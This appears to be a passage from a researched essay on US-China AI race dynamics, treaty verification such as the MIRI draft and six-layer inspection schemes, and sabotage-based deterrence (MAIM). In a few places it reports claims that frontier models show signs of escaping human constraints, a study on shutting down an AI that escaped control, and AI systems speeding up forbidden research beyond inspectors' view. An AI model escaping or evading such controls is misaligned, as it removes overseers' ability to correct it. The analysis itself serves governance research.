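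If a country accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline pace, its chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That increase is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and accelerating costs *c*. If the increase is worth more than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is worth less, neither has a reason to accelerate first.

For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.25, so the gain from accelerating alone is 0.25 × 80 = 20. The last two columns show what a country can expect from each choice:

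| Cost of the danger (*c*) | Rival's pace | Baseline | Accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Baseline | 60 | 70 |
| 10 | Accelerated | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | Baseline | 60 | 50 |
| 30 | Accelerated | 10 | 30 |

When the danger is set at 30, a country does better to keep the baseline pace as long as its rival keeps it too. But if the rival accelerates, the country should accelerate as well, even with the danger set at 1,000, because the rival has already imposed that danger on both. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China would need ways to share information and verify each other's commitments even if they agreed that the danger was larger than the prize.

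That result assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. If the added danger lowered a country's payoff by more than 20 in this example, that country would do better at the baseline pace even against a rival that accelerated. The assumption may be wrong, because two rushed projects create two chances of losing control, and each has to cut corners to keep up with the other.

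Abraham and colleagues also let the race run for many rounds. In each round there is a chance *p* that nobody reaches AGI, and the countries then earn ordinary returns from the AI they have. Let *C* be a country's return when both keep to the baseline pace, and *F* its return when it accelerates alone. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

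They say that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the ordinary returns then count for more. When the danger is large and acceleration is profitable, however, the formula gives the opposite result. If the cost is 30, as in the example, and accelerating alone earns 5 more per round than restraint, the condition for cooperation holds only when *p* is below two thirds, which means the chance of reaching AGI is above one in three per round. The countries would race while AGI seemed remote and would have reason to stop once the chance passed that level. It is unclear whether they could still agree on checks by then.

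### Disagreement about the danger

RAND's model assumes that both countries see the same risks, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real countries may not. One government that thinks the risk is low is enough to undo restraint. Suppose again that losing control is worth 0, and that A puts the chance of this at 50% while B puts it at 5%. B then values racing alone at 3.8 and restraint at 3, so it races. If A realises this, A will race too, even though it thinks the race is very dangerous.

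Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some leaders might see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance that everybody dies. They answer that an alliance of frightened great powers could deter a country with such leaders, by force if necessary. That could work against a small state, but it is much harder to see how it would work if the confident government were American or Chinese.

Another objection applies even when both governments are frightened. A state that pushes its AI slightly past the agreed limit keeps the whole advantage, while its rival bears half the extra risk. Suppose each step past today's systems gives a state 3 units of benefit from useful products and 3 from power taken from its rival. The added danger amounts to a loss of 1 unit for each side at the first step, 2 at the second, and so on. Since the power one state gains is power the other loses, only the first step benefits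 the two states taken together, but a state thinking only of itself would gain from each of the first five.

If the danger were twice as great, the states would do best together by taking no steps, but each would still gain by taking two. Greater fear makes the agreed limit stricter and reduces the temptation to exceed it, but doesn't remove that temptation.

This objection is strongest if the danger rises gradually. Nobody knows which step would be fatal, so each one carries some chance of disaster that leaders can weigh against the advantage, and they are tempted to take it. If everybody knew that the next step would be fatal, no sane leader would take it, and the limit would need little enforcement.

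### What Beijing and Washington say about the danger

Whether leaders see restraint as in their own interest therefore depends on what they believe about the danger. Their public statements are weak evidence of those beliefs, since leaders can talk about danger without committing to anything, but both governments began to talk about it more in 2026.

In July, a Xinhua overview by the reporter Zhang Xiaoru, *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* (张, 2026), led with data security, biased algorithms and misuse. In September, after American researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction, China dismissed what it called "fearmongering". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI that month. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reported that the essay named six main risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime.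 *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) pointed out that it didn't mention extinction. Chen worried most about deepfakes and influence campaigns disturbing social stability.

The language in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, was much stronger. On 16 November it published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan added that no country could handle such risks alone. The journal repeated the passage eleven days later in an online extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

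*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. But it adds that some readers may take the language as the journal's own view, and that the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

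The passage also takes up only a few lines of a long essay, much of which is about the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan wants AI to stay under human control but doesn't call for anyone to slow down. The essay proposes that countries build trust on less sensitive subjects first, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which is sensible but leaves the most dangerous projects until last.

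American statements are harder to interpret. Trump has said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", and on 20 November he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs reports. His administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the first remark may not be about systems that outthink humans. Two months earlier, he had also said that whoever wins with AI wins, which is closer to the original game than to the version in which a lone racer gets 2.

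Neither government says in any of these statements that a country would harm itself by reaching superintelligence first. The American commentator Noah Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, argued in September that China still had to become "properly scared". But American warnings may not scare it. Beijing sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), and a country that is ahead would have reason to exaggerate the danger if it wanted its rival to stop.

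A government's warning would be easier to believe if that government also gave something up. In an essay published on the day the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips, Qing Yuan blamed unilateral export controls for the loss of trust between the great powers.

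## The view that checks and penalties can replace trust

A government that fears advanced AI may keep racing to build it if it can't tell whether its rival has stopped. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

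Some researchers and former officials think rivals can get around this problem without trusting each other. A state that expects others to catch and punish it for cheating has a reason to comply, even if its leaders are dishonest. Wagman (2026) formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, she accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that compliance becomes the rational choice.

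Wagman proposes that states agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research, and slow or pause particular kinds of development when those signs appear. But someone would have to measure the signs inside a rival's laboratories, which is harder than counting its chips.

### How good the checks have to be

In the two-state game described earlier, a state gets 3 per round when both sides comply. Let *W* be the value of cheating successfully, *L* what a cheater gets if others catch it, and *d* the chance that they catch it before it gains a lasting lead. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

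3 ≥ (1 − *d*) × *W* + *d* × *L*,

which rearranges to

*d* ≥ (*W* − 3) / (*W* − *L*).

Suppose that following the rules is worth 3, successful cheating is worth 4, and the only penalty for getting caught is a return to racing, which is worth 2. Checks then have to catch cheating at least half the time to deter it. If transformative AI makes successful cheating worth 10, they have to catch it 87.5% of the time. A penalty that leaves the cheater with −20 would lower that to about 23%. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for weak checks, as long as the cheater believes that somebody will impose them.

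The honest state needs more reassurance than this. As before, suppose A gets −10 if B secretly gets ahead for good. If A catches B in time, both go back to racing and get 2, the same as without an agreement. With *t* as the chance that B tries to cheat, A should sign when

3(1 − *t*) + *t*(2*d* − 10(1 − *d*)) ≥ 2.

If A thinks there is a one in ten chance that B will try to cheat, the checks only have to catch 25% of attempts for signing to be worthwhile. If A thinks the chance is one in two, they have to catch about 92%. If A is certain that B will try, A gains nothing by signing even if the checks are perfect. So checks can't replace trust completely, but they can change what A has to trust. B is less likely to cheat if it expects to fail, so A can rely on B's self-interest instead of its honesty.

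### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote the most complete treaty text of this kind. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. Their November 2025 draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI. They acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

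The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only techniques on an agreed list |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

A tighter limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of existing models. These limits are strict, given that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ to train. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use compute as a stand-in.

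To make the limits enforceable, the draft requires states to put every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. That many chips would need about a week to reach the 10²² mark and two years to reach 10²⁴. States would have 120 days to register their chips. They would then have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories. The draft bans research that would make training much more efficient, since otherwise models would keep improving within the compute limits.

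Enforcement under the draft agreement escalates in steps. A state accused of a violation has five days to explain itself. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, an executive council can order an inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. At first, the council consists only of the United States and China. If it finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment. They could do the same to a country outside the agreement. A state may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large groups of chips.

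Critics have told the MIRI team that China always breaks its word and would start a secret project. The team answers that such a project would need many chips and skilled researchers, and that inspectors can look for both. It adds that leaders who believed a secret project might kill everyone would do almost anything to stop one. The team expects that if the first checks left these leaders in doubt, they would demand more intrusive ones and threaten to destroy the data centres of any state that refused.

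The part of the plan about chips and researchers holds regardless of what leaders believe. But the threat of force works only if leaders are frightened enough to carry it out, so it depends on the same shared fear as the argument that states would restrain themselves out of self-interest.

### Checking compliance step by step

Verification would begin with each state declaring its data centres and the number and type of chips in each. A declaration alone cannot show whether it is complete, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Satellites can help find undeclared sites, because a large data centre needs substations and power lines and gives off a lot of heat. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a site with around 10,000 H100 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and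 expect difficulty below 100. Some factories use as much electricity as a data centre, so inspectors might also have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had secretly converted it into one.

Inspectors would then compare the declared chips with the number factories had made. This is easier for AI chips than for most goods. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. But China is building its own supply chain, and the count has to be very accurate. If factories had made ten million chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, 100,000 would still be missing, and inspectors would not know whether they were broken, lost or running in secret. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into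 China.

A declared chip can still do forbidden work, so inspectors also need a record of what each data centre runs. The design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies mainly on network taps, devices that copy the data passing between chips. The operator keeps the copies but gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code that lets them detect any later change to the copy. The processors that make the fingerprints could be rigged, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to remove the need for a processor that both sides trust.

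Inspectors then choose some of the records at random and rerun the recorded work in a sealed room with no outside connection, to see whether the results match. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes running such tests in a special data centre that both sides have verified. This is meant to limit the transparency–security trade-off, the risk that access that proves compliance also reveals secrets.

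Inspectors can check a fairly small sample of records. If an operator has falsified 1% of its records and inspectors check 300, the chance that they miss every false one is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the operator has falsified only 0.1%, the same sample misses them all 74% of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 5%. A forbidden training run big enough to matter would probably take up much more than 0.1% of a data centre's work, which would make the false records easier to find. But sampling only tests whether the records are true, and inspectors also have to recognise forbidden work when they see it.

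The remaining checks depend on people. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. It offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and cancels any contract that would keep them quiet. Inspectors could also interview AI researchers and place auditors in companies that used to do the research it forbids. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so tracking them may be feasible.

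### Six layers of verification

None of these checks is reliable enough alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, therefore combines six of them. It covers rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip logs traces of what it runs | The supplier may have built in a back door | Needs research, and states may have to replace older chips |
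| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with what the operator declared | The taps themselves must be secure | Needs research, but some versions would fit existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors re-run declared work and check that it accounts for all the computing done | An operator might design work to fool the test | Needs research, but could fit existing chips |
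| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | The few who know may be loyal | Ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie convincingly | Little preparation needed |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other states can't easily check the findings | States already do this |

Suppose a chip maker had hidden a back door that let a government falsify the chips' logs. A network tap from a different supplier would still record the data moving between the chips, and a power meter might show that the data centre had done more work than its operator declared. Neither device would reveal a second, undeclared data centre, but an electrician who helped build it might.

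The benefit of adding layers depends on whether they fail independently. Three independent layers that each had a 40% chance of exposing a secret project would together have a 78% chance. If all three relied on the same employee speaking up, the combined chance would be no better than 40%. Baker and colleagues describe their layers as largely independent, which is plausible for a power meter and a whistleblower, but less so for whistleblowers and interviews, since a government that intimidates its engineers weakens both.

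Baker and colleagues judge that the three layers based on people could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. They expect states could get around the three layers based on devices until research advances substantially. They found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of them.

Some of that work has begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two pilots from summer 2026. Amodo is testing network taps and recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures. Both projects are tiny compared with a real AI data centre, but a suspicious government would want to see published failures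 most of all.

Export controls could provide practice in verification on a larger scale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, which the United States could introduce in about a year. Washington would learn about chips abroad, but Beijing would learn nothing about American laboratories, so an agreement would need more reciprocal checks.

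### Inspectors inside the laboratories

Some supporters of a slowdown think governments needn't wait for better devices. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of chip use, but not change anything. Most AI companies already record much of what their staff do, so inspectors would mainly need permission to see those records.

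Sceptics reply that neither country would give a rival this much access, and that the devices that might protect secrets aren't yet secure against a determined government. AI Frontiers answers that spies can already steal most of these secrets, so inspections would reveal little more. Even if that's true, governments often tolerate spying they could never publicly approve. The proposal shows that the missing technology is needed mostly to make checks acceptable, and that crude checks would work if both governments were worried enough to allow them.

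Both countries also have to help design any scheme, or one will suspect the other of setting a trap. On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), through the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit. It proposes turning broad goals into concrete claims that the other side can check. Instead of "We develop AI responsibly", for example, a country would claim "These chips are running finished models and not training new ones", which is one of Amodo's examples.

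Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, which correspond roughly to inspectors and audits (oversight-based), technical evidence that a claim is true (proof-based), and controls on chips and data centres (infrastructure-based). They think the methods vary in maturity, and they call for research that both countries can trust, testing, and contact with officials and industry. Their paper doesn't commit either government to anything, but it suggests that experts from both countries can at least work from the same list of options.

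IFP, a US think tank, recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) likewise argues for starting early with an incomplete system, so that governments could quickly close the gaps once they wanted to. It concludes that the foreseeable problems of checking AI would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed, given such preparation and secure ways of inspecting chips.

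### Hardware that reports and hardware that prevents

A report of a violation is only useful if somebody acts on it. Engineers could instead build rules into the equipment so that a forbidden training run fails, an approach called hardware-enabled guarantees. A crude version would connect chips with ordinary, slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so a data centre with slow cables could serve users but not train large models. A more ambitious version would be a chip that stopped working unless several governments regularly renewed its licence.

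Suppose again that successful cheating is worth 4 and a return to racing is worth 2. One chip reports 90% of forbidden runs, but other states have only a 50% chance of responding. A cheater then faces a 45% chance of punishment, so cheating is worth 0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 4 = 3.1. Another chip blocks 90% of forbidden runs, and nobody punishes the attempt. A blocked cheater still gets 3, so cheating is also worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1.

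In this example the temptation is the same, but the honest state is much safer with the chip that blocks, because its rival gets ahead in 10% of attempts instead of 55%. A mild penalty for trying would remove the remaining temptation. Licences would also help with open withdrawal, which reports cannot prevent. If a state left the agreement and expelled the inspectors, the other members could stop renewing its licences.

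That protection depends on a lock that a government can't break even with the chip in its own laboratory. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a state's secret attempts to break them. They saw little progress in the year after that estimate appeared.

Whoever controlled the licences for locked chips could also shut down a rival's hospitals, banks or army as those came to depend on AI. Baker and colleagues urge caution about checks that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. But if China had to approve the shutdown of Chinese chips, it could block enforcement against itself. Scher and colleagues mention a different arrangement, in which the United States and China each hold a switch that can permanently disable the other's chips. This would deter cheating, but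 a false alarm or a hacker could destroy a large part of a country's computing power.

### Hidden chips

Any count of chips will miss some. A member of the MIRI team guesses that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape the draft's controls. At the speeds the draft assumes, 10,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit on training in a little over a day and could do about 300 times that much training in a year. Half a million would pass the limit in about half an hour.

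The team replies that hidden chips wear out and would be hard to replace once inspectors were watching the factories. The chips also need electricity and skilled staff. A state could avoid detection by satellites by spreading the chips over many small sites, but training a single model across distant sites is harder, and the draft bans research that would make it easier.

How much this helps depends on how large a secret data centre can be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that the common estimate that intelligence agencies could find one with 10,000 H100s rests on a single analysis, and that researchers have not studied active concealment enough. A state that planned for years to hide a site might be much harder to detect than a company that never tried. Baker and colleagues' layers that rely on people matter most here, because even a well-hidden data centre needs builders and engineers.

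### Algorithms that need less compute

A limit on compute becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit could in three years produce a model that would take 27 times as much compute today. After about two and a half years, a single H100 could do what sixteen do today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved as much compute as about two years of algorithmic progress.

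This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. It requires larger training runs to use only approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method in a declared run would be evidence of a breach of the research ban. But the MIRI team concedes that chip controls alone would not stop such research, because about two thirds of recent innovations were developed with less computing power than 16 H100s. A small group could therefore make an important discovery on equipment that the draft leaves unmonitored. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that published research on verification could also serve as a guide for evaders.

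The draft's plan for research also assumes that people do most of it. In August 2025, the draft allowed running existing models on the grounds that this did not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. That assumption has since become less plausible. When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, one of his reasons was that AI was increasingly speeding up AI development, as Wagman recounts. If AI systems do the research, keeping track of a few thousand scientists is no longer enough, and a data centre that only runs finished models may still be doing forbidden research.

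Scher and colleagues warned that delay would make this kind of monitoring harder and perhaps impossible. Whole-lab inspectors might be able to do it in declared companies by examining the jobs that use the most compute and limiting how long AI systems work unsupervised, but they couldn't monitor a laboratory they didn't know about.

### A state too powerful to punish

Most research on verification covers how to detect violations but not what happens afterward. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves open what response would follow a violation and what it would take to deter one. This gap is serious because the two states that matter most are also the hardest to punish.

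Under the MIRI draft, the executive council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory or block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for these inspections, is stricter because a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council members vote to stop it.

The process is also slow, since allowing five days for an explanation and one for access takes nearly a week even if the council decides at once. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete several runs at the limit in that time. Runs of that size wouldn't produce superintelligence with current methods, so the delay may be tolerable at first, but it becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve.

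The draft addresses both problems by letting a member act without the council. Each of the two powers keeps its own intelligence effort, and either may take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence of a dangerous project. A veto would also look suspicious. Baker and colleagues note that other states could presume that a country that refuses to cooperate has something to hide, as they do in nuclear inspections. But a government might refuse because the site holds unrelated military secrets, and its rival would then have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power over an ambiguous refusal.

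Few leaders would carry out that threat unless they already thought the project might kill them. Sanctions are more believable, though the United States and China could both retaliate. AI Frontiers points out that the chip supply chain is fragile enough for either country to disrupt it, which gives each some leverage short of war.

Such threats work much better against smaller states. If the United States and China enforced an agreement together, they could cut almost any other country off from advanced chips. Against each other, their most credible penalty is to start racing again. In the earlier calculation, with successful cheating worth 10, that penalty deters a cheater only if the checks detect cheating at least 87.5% of the time, and early enough for the other side to catch up.

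## The view that deterrence or limits inside the state are safer than agreements

In the MIRI draft, force is a last resort after inspections and sanctions have failed. Some people who doubt that treaties will hold would start with the threat of force and let any agreement follow from it. Others worry more that their own government might ignore its constitution once it had powerful AI, so they look for ways to limit the government from inside.

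### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed the best-known plan that relies on threats, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence that could dominate it, and a government that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. The attacks could start with covert tampering and hacking and escalate to missile strikes on data centres.

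The plan works only if governments are afraid enough to attack. They might fear that a state with a decisive lead in AI would use it to threaten their country's survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling". They might also fear that the leading state would lose control of its system and harm everyone.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference in a formula. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage to the attacker if it doesn't, and *I* the cost of trying. A first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

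(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If π is 10%, *D* is 1,000 and *I* is small enough to ignore, the prize has to be worth more than 9,000. Doubling the damage doubles that figure, so a more destructive war is easier to deter.

A state that loses a race to powerful AI has no second strike, so MAIM has to stop a rival's project before it succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this and compare MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme rather than to nuclear retaliation.

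If a successful bid for superintelligence is worth 10 to a state and a failed one is worth 2, the formula for treaty checks in the previous section implies that sabotage has to work at least 87.5% of the time to deter that state. For sabotage to work, the rival has to notice the project, decide to strike, and do enough damage. Even if each step had a 95% chance of success, the chance of all three succeeding would be only 86%.

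Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a more serious problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that loses its AI programme to sabotage ends up roughly where it would have been if it had stopped voluntarily, so it loses little by trying. In the formula, this raises the value of failure from 2 to almost 3, the value of restraint. If failure is worth 2.8, sabotage would have to work 97% of the time to deter the state.

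Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its progress. If the state also refused to negotiate, its rivals would know what it intended and could justify stronger action. Such action would make failure worse for the state, but probably by threatening things other than its AI project. David Abecassis points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this shifts deterrence from making the project fail to punishing the country that attempted it, which carries a much higher risk of war.

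### Finding the project and stopping it

Deterrence requires each government to know what the other is building. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold warns that governments may not be able to follow a rival's progress, and that a sudden jump in ability could surprise them. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that even outsiders who can see a project may struggle to tell how dangerous its models are.

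Abecassis also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but a state that can't see inside a project doesn't know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects, and that security at most AI laboratories is lax enough for a well-resourced state to get in.

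The next difficulty is that sabotage may not do enough damage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, US and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and US cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These are only mildly encouraging, since North Korea still built nuclear weapons. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis.

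AI developers can also restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, players acting as the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. He notes that this is a limited sample.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident because the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Cutting off a data centre's electricity might be less effective than it seems. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines how US authorities could shut down an AI system that had escaped control, and describes two recent cases in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power.

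Sabotage may also become harder over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM therefore want both sides to leave their projects somewhat vulnerable to sabotage. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists policies that would help, such as building data centres far from cities and military bases, and not aiming for the highest level of cybersecurity.

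*AI Security Priorities* (2026) instead advises the US government to adopt a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging American AI, with sanctions and other penalties announced in advance. That strategy would be hard to combine with leaving American AI open to sabotage. Staying exposed would also be a form of restraint, and each government would have reason to cheat by secretly protecting its most important site.

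### Thresholds and escalation

A threat works best if the other side knows what will trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own, as one such trigger. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. Abecassis thinks it might happen too fast for anyone to identify it and respond.

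It may also be unclear when a recursion has begun. Wildeford and Delaney worry that a state could approach the threshold in steps so small that none seems worth a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages have arguably begun, because AI coding agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering. If so, governments would have to set the threshold partway through a process already under way in both countries.

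Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. But Wildeford and Delaney use almost the same example against MAIM. If China hacked an American AI project, it too would have to wonder whether the United States would respond with nuclear weapons, so the ambiguity that is supposed to deter states from racing to build AI also deters their rivals from sabotaging them.

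Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over a project that looks harmless. They think either might risk war if the other were clearly about to gain a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. If they are right, deterrence would become more credible as the time left to negotiate ran out.

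Delaney estimated the chance that the whole argument holds, treating the United States as the racer and China as the saboteur for simplicity. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three steps hold. The inputs are one researcher's guesses, but even if each were 80%, the result would be only 51%.

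Abecassis would move the threshold much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. That would make MAIM similar to the MIRI treaty plan, except that it would rely on threats instead of a signed treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect deterrence to lead to agreements, because they think states will accept inspections once the alternative is a constant threat of attack.

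Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a government doesn't have to believe a rival's promises, but it must trust its own spies to judge a foreign project correctly and the rival's leaders to stay calm after an attack. If both sides must also leave their projects exposed to attack, each again has to place some trust in the other's restraint.

Two of Rehman's co-authors have since worked on alternatives that don't depend on sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that losing the lead would not be a disaster. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy requires less trust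 in a rival than any treaty does, but they don't intend it to slow AI development, so it would do little for people whose main fear is loss of control.

### One national project or several

A government that expects sabotage has a reason to gather its AI work into one heavily guarded project. Whether that is wise depends partly on how far the government can be trusted.

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) compares a single Western project with several competing ones. The US government would probably need to play a large role in a single project. Having only one project would end the race among Western companies and give foreign spies fewer places to attack. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If pooling resources gave the United States a much larger lead, it might feel able to slow down, but China might also speed up in response.

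Hadshar and Davidson weigh these possible benefits against the danger of concentrating so much power in one organisation. According to Forethought, the research group that published their work, they think it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but tentatively guess that it would be bad because of this danger. They would rather improve whichever arrangement comes about than push for a single project.

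The number of projects also affects the risk of accidents. If each project had an independent 5% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one of five would do so would be about 23%. With a single project, the risk would be 5%, or perhaps lower if the end of competition left more time for safety. But no rival project would have the computing power and expertise to resist if the people in charge misused theirs.

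If there is only one AI project, citizens and foreign governments have to trust whoever controls it. Having several projects requires them to trust the companies to check one another and the government not to interfere, and a government that can nationalise its AI companies can combine the projects into one. Foreign inspectors would find a single site easier to monitor, but they would rely on one government for access to all of it.

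Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice without anyone planning it.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

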